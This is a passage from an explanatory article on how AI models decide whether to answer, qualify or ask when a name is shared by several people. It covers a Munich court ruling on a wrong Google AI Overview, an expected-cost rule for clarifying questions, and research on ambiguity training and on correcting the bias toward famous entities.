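On May 28, 2026, the Munich Regional Court I granted a publishing house an interim injunction against Google over a related error (case 26 O 869/26). Google's AI Overview had wrongly described the publisher as running subscription scams and operating under changing names. Vetrugno's commentary on the ruling, *Who Speaks When the Algorithm Speaks?*, doesn't attribute the mistake to a shared name or to another company's fame.

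Following the links could have exposed the error, because the overview made claims that appeared nowhere in the pages it cited. That check would not have worked for the two Battles, since the material about them was accurate. The court still held that the overview reads as a complete answer with no visible warning that it may be unreliable, and that the possibility of cross-checking doesn't remove Google's liability. Germany's Federal Court of Justice is due to consider the wider question of liability in an appeal from a different case, decided in Hamm.

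## When should a model answer, qualify or ask, and what makes it do so?

Asking which person a user means can prevent an answer about the wrong one, which users can rarely spot. But asking every time a name is shared would delay many users unnecessarily, because most of them mean the most famous bearer. If 999 of every 1,000 people who ask where Abe Lincoln was born mean the president, a model that replies "Which Abe Lincoln?" delays 999 people to help one. The model would also have to ask about nearly everybody, because so many names are shared.

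Wikipedia's editors face a similar decision when several articles could have the same title. Under their guideline, a subject is the "primary topic" if readers who search for the title are much more likely to want it than any other subject, and more likely to want it than all the others combined. A subject can also be primary because of its long-term significance. The two criteria sometimes conflict. Readers who search for "Apple" are more likely to want the company, but the fruit has greater long-term significance, and the article titled "Apple" is about the fruit.

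A line at the top of the primary topic's article links to the other subject, or to a list if there are several. If no subject is primary, the plain title leads to the list, and readers have to choose a subject before they can read an article.

A subject can pass the usage test even if only slightly more than half of readers want it. This low bar works because readers can easily notice and correct a mistake. A reader who wanted the trombonist but lands on the president's article can see the mistake immediately and use the link at the top of the page to get to the right article. A chat answer that gives only a birthplace doesn't show which person it is about or offer a link to the other, so a model should be surer of the referent before it gives one.

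### When is a question worth its cost?

A simple rule compares the cost of asking with the cost of a mistake. It uses four quantities:

- *p* is the probability that the asker means the famous bearer.
- *V* is the value of a right answer.
- *L* is the loss from a wrong one.
- *c* is the cost of asking, mainly the user's time.

Answering about the famous bearer is worth *pV* − (1 − *p*)*L* on average. If asking always leads to the right answer, it is worth *V* − *c*. Asking is therefore better when

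(1 − *p*)(*V* + *L*) > *c*

The left side is the chance of a mistake multiplied by its total harm, which includes the user not getting the right answer. The idea dates back to at least 2000, when Paek and Horvitz proposed that a dialogue system should estimate the probability of each thing a user might mean, then act or ask according to expected value (as recounted in *When to Ask, When to Answer*).

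Suppose a right answer is worth 1 and asking a question first reduces that to 0.9. If a wrong answer is useless but harmless (*L* = 0), the model should ask when there is more than a 10% chance that the user means somebody else. If a wrong answer does as much harm as a right one does good (*L* = 1), the threshold is 5%. If it does nine times as much harm (*L* = 9), the threshold is 1%.

When the odds are 999 to 1 for the president, the model should simply answer unless a mistake would do about 100 times as much harm as a right answer does good. For the two Michael Jordans, where the odds are 110 to 1, asking is worthwhile when *L* is above about 10.

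When a question contains a clue, *p* should reflect the clue, and a bias toward famous bearers then distorts both the answer and the decision to ask. In the earlier example of a question that touches on music, there was an 8% chance that the asker meant the trombonist. With *L* = 1, a model with accurate probabilities should ask. A model that raises the prior odds to the power 1.5 estimates the chance at 0.3%, so it answers about the president without asking, and would do so even with *L* = 9.

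Asking doesn't always produce the right answer. In Tao and colleagues' tests, models that searched and then asked succeeded about 93% of the time, even with a helpful simulated user. If asking succeeds with probability *s*, the condition becomes (*s* − *p*)(*V* + *L*) > *c*. With *s* = 0.93 and *L* = 1, the threshold rises from 5% to 12%.

### Answering and naming the alternative

A model can also answer, specify whom it means and mention the other person with the same name. For example, it could reply, "President Abraham Lincoln was born in Hardin County, Kentucky. The jazz trombonist Abe Lincoln was born in Lancaster, Pennsylvania." This serves the same purpose as Wikipedia's link. People who meant the president get their answer immediately, and the collector can see that there are two men.

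Whether this is the best response depends partly on how many people read the extra sentence. Suppose reading it subtracts 0.02 from the value of the response, nine in ten people who meant the other bearer notice it, and following it up subtracts 0.1 for them. The table shows the best response for different chances that the asker means the other bearer, with *V* = 1 and *c* = 0.1 as before.

| Loss from a wrong answer (*L*) | Just answer | Answer and name the alternative | Ask first |
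|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Below 2.5% | 2.5% to 42% | Above 42% |
| 1 | Below 1.2% | 1.2% to 28% | Above 28% |
| 9 | Below 0.2% | 0.2% to 7% | Above 7% |

The penalties here are guesses, but naming the alternative is the best choice across a wide range of values because it takes so little of the user's time.

Qualifying an answer doesn't help when the model takes an irreversible action. If a model cancels a flight and then mentions that there were two passengers called Sophia Silva, the warning comes too late. Naming every alternative is also impractical when hundreds of entities share a name. Kim, Kim and colleagues (2024), in *Aligning Language Models to Explicitly Handle Ambiguity*, considered having models present every possible answer but decided there could be too many. A model could still name the most likely alternative.

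### Why web text is a poor guide to what people mean

All these decisions depend on *p*. The easiest way to estimate it is to count how often each bearer of the name appears on the web, but people don't ask about bearers in proportion to those counts. They look up themselves, their colleagues and local places, which the web may hardly mention.

Suppose a footballer has 100,000 mentions in a model's training text and a dentist with the same name has 10. Going by those counts, the chance that a question is about the dentist is 0.01%, so the model should answer about the footballer even if *L* is 9. But if 1,000 people a month ask the model about the footballer and 60 patients ask about the dentist, the real chance is nearly 6%, and the model should at least mention the dentist.

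The model may be unable to recall a dentist with so few mentions. It can still say that its answer is about the footballer, which takes a few words and lets a patient see the mistake.

Wikipedia page views are a somewhat better guide because they count readers, but they cover only people who have articles. Records of past questions would be better still, provided they come from the same audience, since users of a jazz forum and a history website mean different people by "Lincoln". User corrections would undercount a model's mistakes because users don't correct errors they don't notice.

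### Training a model to pay for its questions

*When to Ask, When to Answer* trains models with the scoring used above. A right answer earns 1 point, a wrong one loses 1 point, and each question loses 0.1. The tests use shopping dialogues in which a customer refers to an item, such as "that jacket", and the model has to work out which one. The model gets a list of candidates with details like brand, price and position, and can ask up to three questions, which a scripted customer always answers truthfully.

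The table compares several ways of deciding when to ask on 2,483 customer turns, all using the model Qwen2.5 7B.

| Policy | Right item | Clear turns with a needless question | Ambiguous turns without a question | Average score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Never ask | 79.2% | 0% | 100% | 0.584 |
| Model's normal behaviour | 78.2% | 51.9% | 73.9% | 0.486 |
| Always ask once | 89.2% | 100% | 0% | 0.684 |
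| Ask when confidence is low | 84.5% | 0% | 40.2% | 0.646 |
| Imitate an ideal questioner | 99.0% | 0% | 0% | 0.938 |
| BACE | 99.2% | 0% | 0.1% | 0.940 |

Without training or instructions on when to ask, the model scored lower than it would have by never asking. In a smaller set of 960 turns, 368 of its first replies counted as questions. Of these, 234 were offers or follow-ups not meant to clarify anything, such as offering to add something to the cart, and only six asked which item the customer meant.

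The imitation method trained the model to copy the choices of a program that is given the right item and picks the question that best narrows the list. BACE, the researchers' own method, keeps that trained model fixed and has it write both a question and an answer at each turn. A small added component learns from the scores which of the two to send. Two standard forms of trial-and-error training scored slightly below imitation, at 0.926 and 0.918.

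The near-perfect results are largely due to the test's design. When a turn is clear, the list contains only one item, so the model can tell from the list's length whether to ask. A model answering a question about Abe Lincoln has no such list, so it must recall the trombonist of that name before it can recognize the ambiguity.

The test also has no item that is much more likely than the others, as a famous bearer of a name often is. With two equally likely items, a guess has a 50% chance of being wrong, far above the 5% threshold that the scoring implies. The best policy is therefore to keep asking until one item is left, and over 99% of BACE's decisions followed that rule. Applied to shared names, the rule would make BACE ask which of the two Lincolns is meant every time, even at odds of 999 to 1. The experiment therefore shows that training can nearly eliminate needless questions when the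 candidates are given, but it doesn't show that a model can learn when one bearer is likely enough that it needn't ask.

BACE's small advantage over imitation also took 18 to 19 hours of training on one graphics processor, on top of 3.3 hours for the imitation stage. In one shorter BACE run, the model swung between asking on most ambiguous turns and asking on none.

### Learning from the model's own uncertainty

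In 2024, Kim and colleagues trained Llama 2 and Mistral models to ask about questions that the models themselves found ambiguous. Their method has four steps:

1. The model answers questions from AmbigQA, and the researchers set aside those it gets wrong. An ambiguous question counts as wrong unless the model asks for clarification.
2. The model rewrites each of these questions more specifically. If its uncertainty about the wording falls by more than a set amount, the researchers treat the original as ambiguous, whatever its human label.
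3. They pair each such question with a request for clarification.
4. They train the model on these pairs and an equal number of questions that it had handled correctly.

The table shows how Llama 2 7B did on 500 clear trivia questions and 500 that GPT-4o had made ambiguous. Both scores run from 0 to 100. The first rises when the model asks for clarification of ambiguous questions and falls when it asks needlessly. The second rises when the model answers clear questions correctly.

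| Method | Ambiguous questions | Clear questions |
|---|---|---|
| No instruction about ambiguity | 0.0 | 47.7 |
| Instruction to point out ambiguity | 68.1 | 27.2 |
| Training on all 10,036 labelled questions | 71.3 | 58.1 |
| Kim and colleagues' method, with 3,088 questions | 75.5 | 63.0 |

The instruction mostly made the model call questions ambiguous. Its score on clear questions fell sharply, and its 68.1 in the first column is only slightly above the 66.7 that a model would get by calling every question ambiguous. The later Qwen3.5 27B behaved similarly when a prompt encouraged it to ask for clarification.

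Training worked better, but the rise in the second column exaggerates the improvement on clear questions. That score also counts any answer to an ambiguous question as an error. If the model answered all 1,000 questions before training, its score of 47.7 means it got about 72% of the clear ones right. Some or all of the rise to 63.0 could therefore come from the model answering fewer ambiguous questions.

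The method did less well on questions whose answer depends on a place. The better of its two versions scored 43.1 on the ambiguous ones, compared with about 34 for calling every question ambiguous. That version must have missed many ambiguous questions, often asked for clarification needlessly, or both. Kim and colleagues also counted the clear questions that a model answered correctly before training but asked the user to clarify afterwards. Their method caused fewer of these than the other training methods they tried.

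It can't teach a model to ask about an interpretation that the model has never learned. The paper's example is a question about a "national championship", which a model can recognize as ambiguous only if it has information about several championships. Similarly, a model that has never encountered the trombonist Abe Lincoln can't recognize that the name might refer to him.

A suspected problem with ordinary training is that people judge a clarifying question before the user has replied to it. Later methods try to credit questions for the better answers they make possible. According to *When to Ask, When to Answer*, ACT (2025) trains a model on pairs of responses that contrast asking with answering, and CollabLLM (2025) rewards replies for their effects on simulated later turns.

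### Reducing the pull of fame

Other remedies try to improve the model's choice of entity, so that it has less need to ask. An entity linker that learns about each entity only from text that mentions it has little data on rare ones. Bootleg, the linker that did best in Chen and colleagues' tests, also learns about types and relations recorded in Wikidata, which rare entities can share with better-known ones. After seeing many musicians, it can associate "plays the trombone" with musicians in general and apply that to one it has hardly seen.

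Bootleg's developers wanted to stop it from relying on memorised details of individual entities, so they hid those details during part of the training, more often for rare entities. They also automatically labelled extra mentions of entities in Wikipedia, including pronouns that probably refer to an article's subject.

In those tests, Bootleg did much better than BLINK, the next best system, on both famous and obscure people, so improving results for obscure people need not worsen them for famous ones. But the two systems also differ in ways other than training, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the training.

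Bootleg's developers found that this training sometimes makes the model miss an entity whose title exactly matches the text, because it learns to rely less on details of individual entities. Entity types also can't distinguish two musicians with the same name.

*Large Language Models Systematically Favor Popular Options* proposes a correction that needs no retraining. It multiplies the probability a model gives each multiple-choice option by a weight:

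weight = 1 − *b* × (popularity of the option ÷ popularity of the most popular option)

The strength of the correction, *b*, varies by question. A small statistical model estimates it from features like the popularity of the chosen option and the language model's confidence. The researchers fit this statistical model on about 10% of the questions and their correct answers.

In the paper's worked example, a model gives 40% to the most popular option and 20% to the right one, which is 38% as popular. With *b* at 0.73, their weights are 0.27 and 0.72. Multiplying the percentages by these weights gives 0.107 and 0.144, so the right answer now ranks first.

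The correction raised average accuracy across 22 models from 43.8% to 75.8% on questions where every wrong option was more popular than the right one. This gain is less impressive than it looks, because always choosing the least popular option would score 100% on those questions.

The gain with random wrong options, from 42.5% to 49.6%, is a better guide, although the right answers to those questions also tended to be obscure. When the wrong options were meant to be less popular, accuracy rose from 43.3% to 45.8%, and the researchers conclude that the correction does no harm in such cases. But this was a weak test of harm, because some of those questions used random wrong options instead.

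Prompts had much less effect. On one set of questions with popular wrong options, the researchers warned four models not to choose by fame or told them to reason step by step. The effects ranged from a loss of about 4 points to a gain of about 4.

The correction also requires the model's probabilities, which many commercial services don't provide, as well as page views and some questions with known answers.

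Discounting fame could easily do more harm than good when people share a name, because fame is strong evidence of whom a user means, even though it is weak evidence of which quiz answer is right. In the example of a question that touches on music, a model that ignored the prior completely would follow the clue and choose the trombonist, so it would be wrong for 99,900 people instead of 9,000. A correction for names should reduce an exaggerated prior to its proper weight, which again requires a good estimate of *p*.

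### Checking a name before the work starts

Choosing the wrong person does more harm when a long task depends on the choice. *MIMEO* (Kassis, 2026) describes a tool that gathers an expert's public work and turns it into a file for AI agents to consult. Before starting its research, the tool uses one web search and one language model call to decide whether the name is ambiguous. If it is, the user picks a candidate. If nobody is available to choose, the tool stops and shows the user how to specify the person.

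Eight logged runs averaged about 38 model calls and seven minutes each, so the check adds little to the cost of a run. If every call cost the same and choosing the wrong person wasted the whole run, the check would break even if it prevented a mistake in about one run in 38. The main drawback is delay, since a job left to run overnight may stop at the check and produce nothing by morning.

The tool's later safeguards may not catch a mix-up. The tool checks that quotations appear in the pages it collected, but a quotation from a namesake would pass if the tool had collected that person's pages. Kassis gives the example of a file that combines an economist with a basketball coach without warning.

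The eight runs covered prominent researchers such as Judea Pearl and Demis Hassabis, so they show little about how the check would handle an obscure person with a famous namesake. A single search for "Abe Lincoln" could return only pages about the president, and the tool might then not stop. A user who already knows about the president can avoid this by adding a description such as "jazz trombonist" at the start.
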